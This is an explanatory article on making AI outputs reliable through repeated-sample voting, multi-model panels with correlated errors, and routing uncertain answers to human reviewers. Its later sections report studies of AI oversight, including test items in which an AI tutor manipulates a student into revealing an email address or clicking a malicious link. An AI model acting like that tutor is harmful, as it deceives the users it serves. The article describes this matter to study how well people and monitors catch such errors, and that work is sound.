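Voting helped on the smallest of these puzzles, where o4-mini finished only 14% of the time with one sample per move. But although most moves were almost always right, a few were wrong more than half the time once there were 12 or more checkers of each colour. In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, no move had an error rate above 8% for o4-mini with up to 12 disks.

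The hardest moves involved long rows of identical checkers. When writing out the new position, o4-mini tended to leave out a checker and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Numbered disks don't have this problem. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the cells, but they did not try it.

They also left out MAKER's filter, and say it is unclear whether it would catch errors that a model makes consistently. A filter probably would help a great deal with the errors in this experiment. A row with a checker missing or added has the wrong length, so a program that counted the cells could discard it before the vote. By Aksu's formula, that could raise the accuracy on a hard move from below one half to well above it. The experiment therefore shows that voting alone is not enough, but it is weaker evidence against the full MAKER method. Both would still fail on hard steps whose wrong answers look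 normal.

LEAD restores some of the context that MAKER removes. It first samples several independent answers for the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, it prompts the model to write out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it. It takes the answer for the disputed move from each of these sequences, and repeats this until one answer leads by three votes.

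A model's accuracy on a move can depend on where the sample starts. On the hardest move of a puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right in 50% of samples that started at that move, 74% of those that started one move earlier and 100% of those that started two moves earlier. A mistake that is stable in one context may disappear in another, much as rewording a question can turn a bias error into a variance error. Models generally did better with one move per call, but on the larger puzzles, without voting, GPT-5.2 did better when each call could continue for as many moves as it chose.

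LEAD used four to five times as many tokens as voting did with o4-mini. It also accepts an answer without further checks when all the first samples agree, and on the largest puzzles they were often unanimously wrong. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers of each colour, the researchers had to increase the number of initial samples to 70, because success would have been almost impossible with the usual 17 samples.

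On other tasks, repeated runs disagree even less often. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted how individual voters would vote, and gave the same prediction in all five runs for 99.3% to 99.6% of them. Using five runs instead of one did not improve results for the worst-represented group of voters. With so little disagreement, a method like LEAD would almost never reach its second stage.

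### Web pages, tax rules and office documents

Web tasks are closer to ordinary work, but two actions on a website can be equivalent without looking alike. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, had the open model GPT-OSS-120B complete tasks in a browser. Before each click or entry, the model proposed several actions. A separate call to a language model grouped those that meant the same thing, and the agent carried out the most common one.

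On 165 tasks in a set of simulated websites, voting raised success from 38.8% with one proposal per step to 43.2% with ten, but adding more proposals did not raise it further. On 300 tasks on real websites, which took about 17 steps on average, success fell from 22.6% with one proposal to 15.1% with twenty, while tokens per task rose from 169,000 to 3.6 million. Lee and colleagues think that equivalent actions probably still split the vote. Their evidence is limited because they ran the real-website tests only once and used a model to judge success, but success fell with every increase in the number of proposals.

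Having the model read the proposals and choose one worked better than counting them. With five proposals per step, one extra call to do this raised success on the real websites from 20.2% to 27.4%. The extra call did harm when the proposals already agreed, because it sometimes overruled a correct majority. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using it only when the votes are divided. Failed tasks had more divided votes than successful ones, so an operator could also use disagreement to decide when to pause an agent.

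*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) uses agreement similarly in agents that write software. It samples 16 proposed actions at every step and distinguishes those that only gather information from those that change files. It does not simply carry out the most common proposal, because the proposals can agree on an action that reveals little.

Dividing work into the smallest possible steps can make it less accurate than dividing it into larger ones. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) tested how finely to divide decisions about value-added tax on sales between countries. Each decision has five parts: classifying the goods, finding the country whose rules apply, looking up the rate, checking for exemptions and deciding whether the seller or the buyer must account for the tax. Santos divided these parts among one to five model calls, without voting.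 Accuracy was 72% when one call handled everything, 83% for both intermediate arrangements and 77% when each part had its own call.

Most errors began at the choice of country when there was one worker, but with five they tended to begin at the last decision, which depends on all the others. The study was a pilot with 40 invented cases, and the advantage of the intermediate arrangements over the finest one did not reach the threshold Santos had set in advance. Still, it suggests that smaller steps don't automatically make each decision easier, because a worker still has to combine the results.

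Santos also inserted faults into the system. It recovered from calls that timed out, no matter how finely the work was divided. A single false record in the correct format reduced accuracy in every arrangement, and reduced it most where the work was most finely divided. MAKER's warning signs would not catch such a record either, because it is neither too long nor malformed.

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) applied step-by-step voting to invoices, customer support and contracts. Their system draws five samples from a mixture of models, groups the answers by meaning, and increases the number of samples to as many as 13 if the answers disagree. The researchers, who work for a company that sells AI agents, report 3.4 errors per million actions from models that are individually wrong 5% of the time.

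Their own formula for correlated errors doesn't support that figure. It limits the system's error rate to

(1 − ρ) × (error rate if the voters were independent) + ρ × *p*

where ρ is the correlation between the voters' errors and *p* is here the error rate of one voter. The paper gives ρ as about 0.08 for models from different developers. Even if the first term were zero, the second would be 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, so the formula allows up to 4,000 errors per million. The paper claims that the system can tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99. To guarantee 3.4 errors per million with 13 voters, the formula requires the correlation to be below about 0.00005.

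Using several models may still help with the hard steps. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard moves in Checkers Jumping were largely different for each model, so a move that one model keeps getting wrong may be easy for another.

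## Panels of different models

Many developers now sell language models, so a business could put several models on a panel and accept the majority answer. This helps less the more often the models fail on the same items. Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago with programs written by people.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several people separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. If each version fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, two out of three versions will fail together about three times in a million runs.

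*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked separately but used the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

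Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, that would have happened on only about 126. Eight versions failed together on two cases. Versions from different universities also failed together, so shared teachers can't explain the pattern. Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

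A vote among three versions would still have made failures about 19 times rarer. An average version failed on about 702 cases in a million, and the researchers' counts imply that two or more of three randomly chosen versions would fail on about 37. If failures had been independent, that number would have been about one, and voting would have made failures more than 600 times rarer.

N-version programming was long too expensive for anything but safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

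### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group choosing between two options by majority vote. If every member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. When each member is right 68% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time in a group of 9 and more than 99.9% of the time in a group of 99. But if all the members are wrong on the same items, the group's accuracy stays at 68%.

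### Nine models, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured where a panel of language models falls between these extremes. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. Earlier researchers had collected labels from 100 people for each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The models also judged 1,000 pairs from another source and 1,000 items that asked which of two explanations was more plausible.

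Kohli marked each model right or wrong on every item and calculated the correlation between the marks of each pair of models. It is 1 if two models are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The average over all pairs, *r*, was 0.391 on the first set. The *effective number of votes* in a panel of *k* models is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The formula comes from the way averaging reduces random variation. An average of *k* independent votes has 1/*k* of the variance of a single vote. With correlated votes, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, which is what a smaller number of independent votes would give. For Kohli's panel, that number is

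9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

More models with the same overlap would add very little, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would be if the models kept their individual error rates but erred independently. The last row of the table comes from RewardBench, a test in which models pick the better of two responses.

| Items | Average *r* | Effective votes | Panel right | Best single model right | Independent panel, simulated |
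|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three sets with human labels, the panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the independent panel. On the first set, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, when we would expect less than one if their errors were independent.

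Many of those 51 items had no clear answer. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the people chose the label that counted as correct. But ambiguity doesn't explain the overlap in general. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it had the fewest of all on RewardBench, which has definite answers.

The simulation allowed for differences in item difficulty, which Kohli found explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on the first set. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which is a poor guide to how hard an item is for models. Some of the remaining overlap could therefore come from items that are hard for models in general, though the panel would fail on those items whatever the cause of the overlap.

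Choosing models from different developers helped little. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most strongly correlated errors of any pair, at 0.603. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.93, and telling the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall.

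The comparison with the best single model slightly favors that model, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify it. The best model was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. Picking one of the nine models at random would have given the right answer 67.5% of the time on the first set, less often than the panel.

### Are people more independent?

Kohli simulated ten human annotators by drawing ten labels for each item from the pooled human labels. The simulated annotators supplied 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same material, about twice as many as the models, and Kohli suggests that the lack of independence is specific to language models. But simulated annotators have no habits that carry over from one item to the next, so they cannot share a misconception as two real people might. Their errors coincide only because some items divide people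 more than others.

The answer key also favors people because it is the majority opinion of the same 100 annotators. A mistake that most people make counts as the right answer, and a model that avoids it is marked wrong. The comparison does show that the models depart together from the majority human reading more often than ambiguous items alone would cause. It can't show that ten real colleagues would be worth five votes on a question with an independently established answer.

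The number of people a panel is worth also depends on the measure used. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same three kinds of item. Measured by right and wrong answers, as in Kohli's study, the panel had 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, so going from nine models to 32 added none. But the panel's answers reproduced the spread of human opinion about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 random human labels per item would, and they were as varied as 4.2 to 6.5 such labels.

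### Stronger models share more of their errors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found somewhat less overlap among weaker models. Their ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each, chose the better of two responses. The judges' average correlation was 0.206, so their ten votes amounted to 3.51 effective votes.

They then tested three leading models from different developers: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three had only 1.41 effective votes. All three failed together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Across the six leading models in the study, errors overlapped about as much between models from different developers as between Gemini models.

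Hossain and colleagues also showed why the effective number of votes is a poor guide to accuracy. Adding five open models to the six leading ones raised this number from 1.88 to 3.83, because strong and weak models share few errors. But on RewardBench the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models, with an effective number of 1.41, were right 93.3% of the time. On a set of safety questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, against 68.0% for the three leading models.

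Larger surveys had already found that accurate models tend to share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

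Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because exam writers include tempting wrong answers. Two students who had never met would also match more than a third of the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for a different problem, which is that two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. On yes-or-no questions, their measure reduces to

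similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they agree 91% of the time, that is 9 points above expected out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

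The cause is still uncertain. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions raised similarity only slightly. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture did not seem to prevent it. Knight and Leveson proposed that testing their programs removed unusual mistakes first and left the common ones, and the same may be true of language models. Faulty questions could also contribute. If the answer key is wrong, every competent model makes the same "error", and such questions make up a growing share of the failures as models improve. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same confident wrong answer, and lists such flaws as one possible cause alongside similar training.

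Shared errors also bias models that grade other models. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate than the smaller Qwen model. All nine models tested as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A company that uses one model to audit another should therefore check some of the results by hand.

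If one firm's model misjudges an applicant, another firm's model may misjudge them too. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each using a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had chosen at random, though some of them were presumably unsuitable.

### A vote on Colombian law

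Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. That figure is much weaker evidence than it seems, because at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. Some of the shared failures also came from flaws in the test. Two of the ten hardest questions referred to a document the models had not received, and one contained contradictory figures.

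The vote did beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored only 74.6%. The result therefore counts against voting mainly when an organisation already knows which model is best. *From Small to Large* (2026) found much the same on medical questions, where 12 models voting together scored 88.0% and the best one scored 88.3% at about a tenth of the cost. Even the best possible four-model panel, which nobody could have identified without the answers, reached only 89.4%.

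### Choosing members by their errors

If developer names are a poor guide to independence, an operator can measure how much models' errors overlap on items with known answers. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that the most accurate models make the best panel if their errors are independent. When errors overlap, a less accurate model can add more than a more accurate one. Their method builds the panel one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answers provide the most new information about the truth. On medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews, it did better than picking the most accurate models.

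The 32-judge study by Li and colleagues supports this approach. The researchers started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members of each. The models they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The swaps made the panels' errors more varied and raised accuracy slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, without making the panels larger.

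Better selection still can't remove the errors that all the available models share. Turkmen and colleagues derive the error rate that remains when a panel grows without limit:

remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*a*) / √ρ)

Here *a* is the accuracy of each model, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the models' underlying tendencies to err. For the same overlap, ρ is higher than Kohli's *r*. If each model is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, a panel of unlimited size is wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model. Lowering ρ to 0.3 would reduce the panel's error rate to 6%.

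### How many approvals to require

A panel that approves payments or software changes doesn't have to decide by simple majority. It can require four approvals out of five, or all five. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, choose the threshold by minimising

loss = (share of good items rejected) + κ × (share of bad items accepted)

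The weight κ is the number of bad items per good item, multiplied by the ratio of the cost of accepting a bad item to the cost of rejecting a good one. If there is one bad invoice for every ten good ones, and paying a bad invoice costs 40 times as much as holding up a good one, κ is 4.

Suppose that five models each approve 80% of good items and 25% of bad ones, with independent errors.

| Approvals required | Good items rejected | Bad items accepted | Loss if κ = 1 | Loss if κ = 4 |
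|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 10.4% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 1.6% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

A simple majority is best when κ is 1, but four approvals are better when κ is 4.

Shared errors change this calculation, especially for strict rules. If the five models' errors were independent, all five would approve about one bad item in 1,000. If the models always made their errors together, they would all approve one in four, and requiring unanimity would be no safer than asking one model. Unanimous approval can even suggest that an item is bad, if the models' mistaken approvals overlap more than their mistaken rejections.

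Li and Hai tested this with 174,384 votes from 28 models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. ρ averaged about 0.6 between open models from different developers, and was typically close to 1 between repeated samples from one model. The researchers chose thresholds using half of the items and measured the loss on the other half. Simple majorities scored 60.25 (lower is better). Thresholds that reflected how serious each kind of error is, but assumed independent errors, scored 52.50. Thresholds that also reflected shared errors scored 50.77. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from accounting for the seriousness of errors, which an organisation can do without measuring any correlations if it knows how often each model approves good and bad items.

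### When a panel is worth having

A panel makes most sense when nobody knows which model is best for the job, since it usually beats a model picked at random. An operator who can get a few hundred items with reliable answers should collect those first. Kohli's estimates of the effective number stabilized after 200 to 300 items, and the operator could use the same items to measure how accurate each model is and how much a second one adds, both of which will vary with the task.

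Disagreement within a panel can help locate errors even when the panel adds little accuracy. On Kohli's first set, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A reviewer who read every disputed item would find about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have to read 68% of the items. The other 29 errors were on items where all nine models gave the same wrong answer. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses such cases by measuring how often a panel jointly accepts false statements, then checking its approvals against source documents where that risk is high.

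## Sending a model's uncertain answers to people

People are too slow to check everything a model produces, so an operator has to choose which answers they review. *Confidence-based routing* uses a fixed rule to accept an answer when the model's confidence is high and send the item to a person when it is low.

### How the rule works

The operator gets an answer from the model and scores its confidence, either by asking the model how sure it is or by measuring how many of its sampled answers agree. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the operator keeps the model's answer. Otherwise, a person answers the question, and that answer replaces the model's.

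*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives the best threshold for the simplest case, in which reviewers never make mistakes. If an accepted error costs 1 and a review costs *c*, the operator should accept an answer when

*s* ≥ 1 − *c*

where *s* is the probability that the answer is right. If a wrong payment costs $50 and a review costs $5, *c* is 0.10 and the operator should accept only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right. Real reviewers do make mistakes. If they are right with probability *h*, the threshold becomes *h* − *c*, because a review then costs *c* plus the chance that the reviewer gets it wrong. With reviewers who are right 75% of the time, it falls to 0.65.

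When many answers have nearly the same score, a small change in scores can greatly change how many pass a hard cutoff. In one test with a cutoff of 0.90, an adjustment to a Qwen model's scores lowered the highest from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write out what routing does to accuracy:

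combined accuracy = model's accuracy + corrections − spoiled answers

Corrections are the share of all items on which a person replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and spoiled answers are the share on which a person replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Routing therefore works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong and people do better than the model on the items it is unsure about.

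To meet the first condition, a model's confidence scores need a high AUC, meaning that a right answer usually gets a higher score than a wrong one. Good calibration is not enough. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Rescaling the scores can correct a model that is always 20 points too confident, but it can't separate answers that all have the same score.

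Models vary widely in how well they judge their own answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six developers stated their confidence in 167 wrong answers, and 72% of those ratings were 80 or more out of 100. That share fell to about 50% after a provisional re-marking, so a rule that accepted every answer rated 80 or above would still have let through about half of the errors.

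The worst result comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only about 10% of the conjectures. This way of choosing problems exaggerates overconfidence, because the model was more likely to pick conjectures whose chances it overestimated. But an operator who lets a model choose its own work would have the same problem.

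### Checking 1,918 sentences

The best evidence that routing can work comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, with three voting on each.

The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check such sentences. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. The majority verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the confidence score. With only two possible verdicts, the score ranges from 0.5 to 1. The score matched the AI's accuracy fairly well.

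They also recruited 475 people online, not selected for skill at fact-checking, and had them rate the same sentences without the AI's help. Each sentence got 5.5 ratings on average.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Errors in 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% | about 478 |
| Majority of the people | 80.6% | about 372 |
| AI | 87.7% | about 236 |
| AI, with uncertain sentences sent to people | 89.3% | about 205 |
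| The same, with people who saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% | about 167 |

People were clearly less accurate than the AI overall, but on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. These sentences made up 14.6% of the set, so sending them to people raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points (14.6% of the 10.8-point difference), from 87.7% to 89.3%.

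That gain took about 60 hours of human work (5.5 ratings on each of 280 sentences, at the raters' average speed), or two hours for every error removed. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which tends to make a result look better than it is. This probably matters little here, because routing did better than the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 0.74, and it helped again when the researchers collected new ratings.

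### Showing reviewers the evidence but not the verdict

The AI's verdicts on the 280 uncertain sentences were wrong about 40% of the time, but it had already researched them, and it seems wasteful to make people start again. Jain and colleagues tested what to pass on by dividing raters into ten groups, one that worked unaided and nine that saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the groups were right.

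| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure is calculated from the other two in its row.) Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when it was right, but worse than chance when it was wrong. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgment would have been better. It also affects physicians. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the fullest help gave no reliable benefit overall. Search results and quotations were the only form of help that gave a reliable overall benefit.

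A rater who adopts the AI's verdict contributes nothing new. A rater who sees a quotation still has to decide whether it supports the sentence. The quotation can also be useful when the verdict is wrong, because the AI may have found the right page and misread it.

Showing the AI's confidence did not solve this, even though all of these sentences had low scores. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and confidence, but no reasoning, also did significantly worse than unaided raters. Those who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. Raters may still take a score of 60% as a reason to agree when there are only two choices.

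Warnings and extra pay did not help either. Every group that saw AI output was also warned that it could mislead them. In a further experiment, raters could double their pay by getting at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much. Every form of help made raters slower, so they were not simply rushing. One group saw an argument for each verdict. This avoided over-reliance, but those raters were right only 64.9% of the time, perhaps because there was so much to read that they ignored it.

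Other experiments support showing sources. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked a model's answers against a document. They worked faster when they also had passages retrieved from the document or explanations written by a model, but the explanations made them more likely to accept wrong answers. On more complex questions, people may be more accurate when sent to the whole document than when shown passages.

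In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people could open two passages of evidence before they accepted or declined an AI fact-checker's verdict. Adding explanations did not increase over-reliance, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the study. People often used the passages to see through persuasive but misleading explanations. The comparison shows that an explanation may add little harm once people have a verdict. It does not show how much harm the verdict itself does, because everyone in the experiment saw one.

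### When reviewers get better

The 91.3% in the first table comes from a separate experiment in which several people rated each uncertain sentence while viewing the AI's evidence. The majority rating was correct for 84.5% of the 280 sentences. People who had taken part before could join this experiment, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

A later round suggests that much of it did. By then, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Sending the uncertain sentences to unaided people now gave 90.3% accuracy, and showing those people the AI's evidence gave 90.5%, a negligible difference. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

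Experienced raters had presumably learned to find good sources themselves, so the AI's evidence added less. The AI's verdicts could still mislead them. A company that sets up such a review should therefore expect evidence to help new staff most, and test from time to time whether the evidence still helps.

### A much smaller gain on other tasks

Fact-checking single sentences suits this method unusually well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on 1,886 items from nine sources, including reading comprehension, reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science and web research. Three of the sources were conversations or work logs in which an AI assistant might have been deceiving its user, and the task was to judge whether its behaviour was suspicious. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 420 people recruited online answered the same questions.

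The researchers dropped one source because the model got almost everything in it right. They used 40% of the remaining items to adjust the confidence scores and set the thresholds, then tested the result on the other 952. The model was right on 68.9% of these and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, or four more right answers than the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

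| Outcome | Test items | Model's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 0.81 |
| Only the model right | 266 | 0.77 |
| Only the people right | 85 | 0.65 |
| Both wrong | 211 | 0.52 |

Someone who always knew whether to trust the model or the people would have scored 77.8%. That is higher than the model's own score because of the 85 items (8.9% of the total) that only the people got right. Routing sent just nine of those items to people.

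The last column shows why. The model was least confident on questions that people also got wrong, so a low threshold mostly sent people questions they couldn't answer. On 122 test items chosen for the model's especially low confidence, the human majority was right 35.2% of the time and the model 37.7%. A higher threshold would have sent people more of the 85 items, but also more of the 266 that only the model got right. Even the best single threshold, chosen using the correct answers, would have scored only 69.5%.

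On the three deception sources, the model's confidence was uninformative, with an AUC of about 0.50. These sources made up a fifth of the test items but included 28 of the 85 items on which people could have helped. In one source, an AI tutor tried to manipulate its student. People noticed when the tutor was coaxing out a researcher's email address, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links and code. People and the model could each have caught mistakes the other missed, but the confidence scores did not indicate when to rely on which.

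The recruits were not experts, and Xu and colleagues point out that specialists might have added much more on the science questions. Routing achieved a noticeable part of the possible gain only on web research, where accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%. That task is also the most similar to the one Jain and colleagues studied, and an ordinary person with a search engine can do well at it.

### Two suggestions, or part of the question

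Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the low-confidence items. In *top-2 assistance*, the model gives its two most likely answers and briefly explains each. Individual accuracy on the 122 items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

About two thirds of the improvement came from items the model got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items the model got wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. They tended to favour the first suggestion over the second, even when the second was correct. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but people did no worse than without help, so it is weaker evidence of harm than Jain and colleagues' result. The help mainly moved people towards the model's answers, which the operator already had.

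In *subtask delegation*, the model splits a question into parts, nine on average, and answers those it is confident about. People answer the remaining fifth or so, and the model combines all the answers into a final one. This worked for chains of facts. On web research, delegation was 55% accurate on the low-confidence items, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the model alone, though there were only 20 such items.

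It failed badly on graduate-level science, getting one question in 12 right, while unaided people got half right. Sometimes the model was confident about every part but wrong, so it left people nothing to answer, although they could still overrule it.

Delegation got none of the 17 deception items right, because the model split the wrong thing into questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model divided the conversation into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, none of which asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

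### The October 2026 follow-up

Shi and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the previous study, built a larger test from tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. Its 3,957 items come from eight sources and cover topics including cultural knowledge, deception, web research and whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The human majority was right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%.

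This test makes the potential benefit look larger. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a perfect choice between their answers would score 78.0%. People's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's did with Gemini 3 Flash's (0.60). By the formula for effective votes, a person and a model together are worth about 1.42 votes, and the two models 1.25. On seven of the eight sources, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, though they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

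The results on assistance were worse than before. Shi and colleagues offered people either three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores, or an improved form of subtask delegation run by Gemini.

| Help | People's accuracy, all items | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
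| Subtask delegation | 62.5% → 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Delegation slightly raised overall accuracy, but it removed about 40% of the corrections that made people worth consulting. When people chose among three candidates, they rarely picked the right answer if the model had ranked it second or third. On the deception items, they did so in 11% of such cases. Delegation often left people little to do. On the cultural questions, the model had filled in 96% of the parts before they started.

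Part of the damage may have come from poor advice. The assistants could not search the web, while the models they were compared with could on two of the sources. Candidate answers lowered accuracy on web research by 26.3 points. The study also does not establish that people were randomly assigned to the different kinds of help. Still, the pattern matches what Jain and colleagues found with verdicts, and the effect is larger than any in Xu and colleagues' data.

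Routing did not do much better than before. The researchers tried 260 combinations of source, confidence measure, rescaling method and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the model, whichever was better. Routing between Sonnet and unaided people did raise accuracy over all the test items from Sonnet's 67.0% to 68.0%, but the highest possible accuracy was 79.1%.

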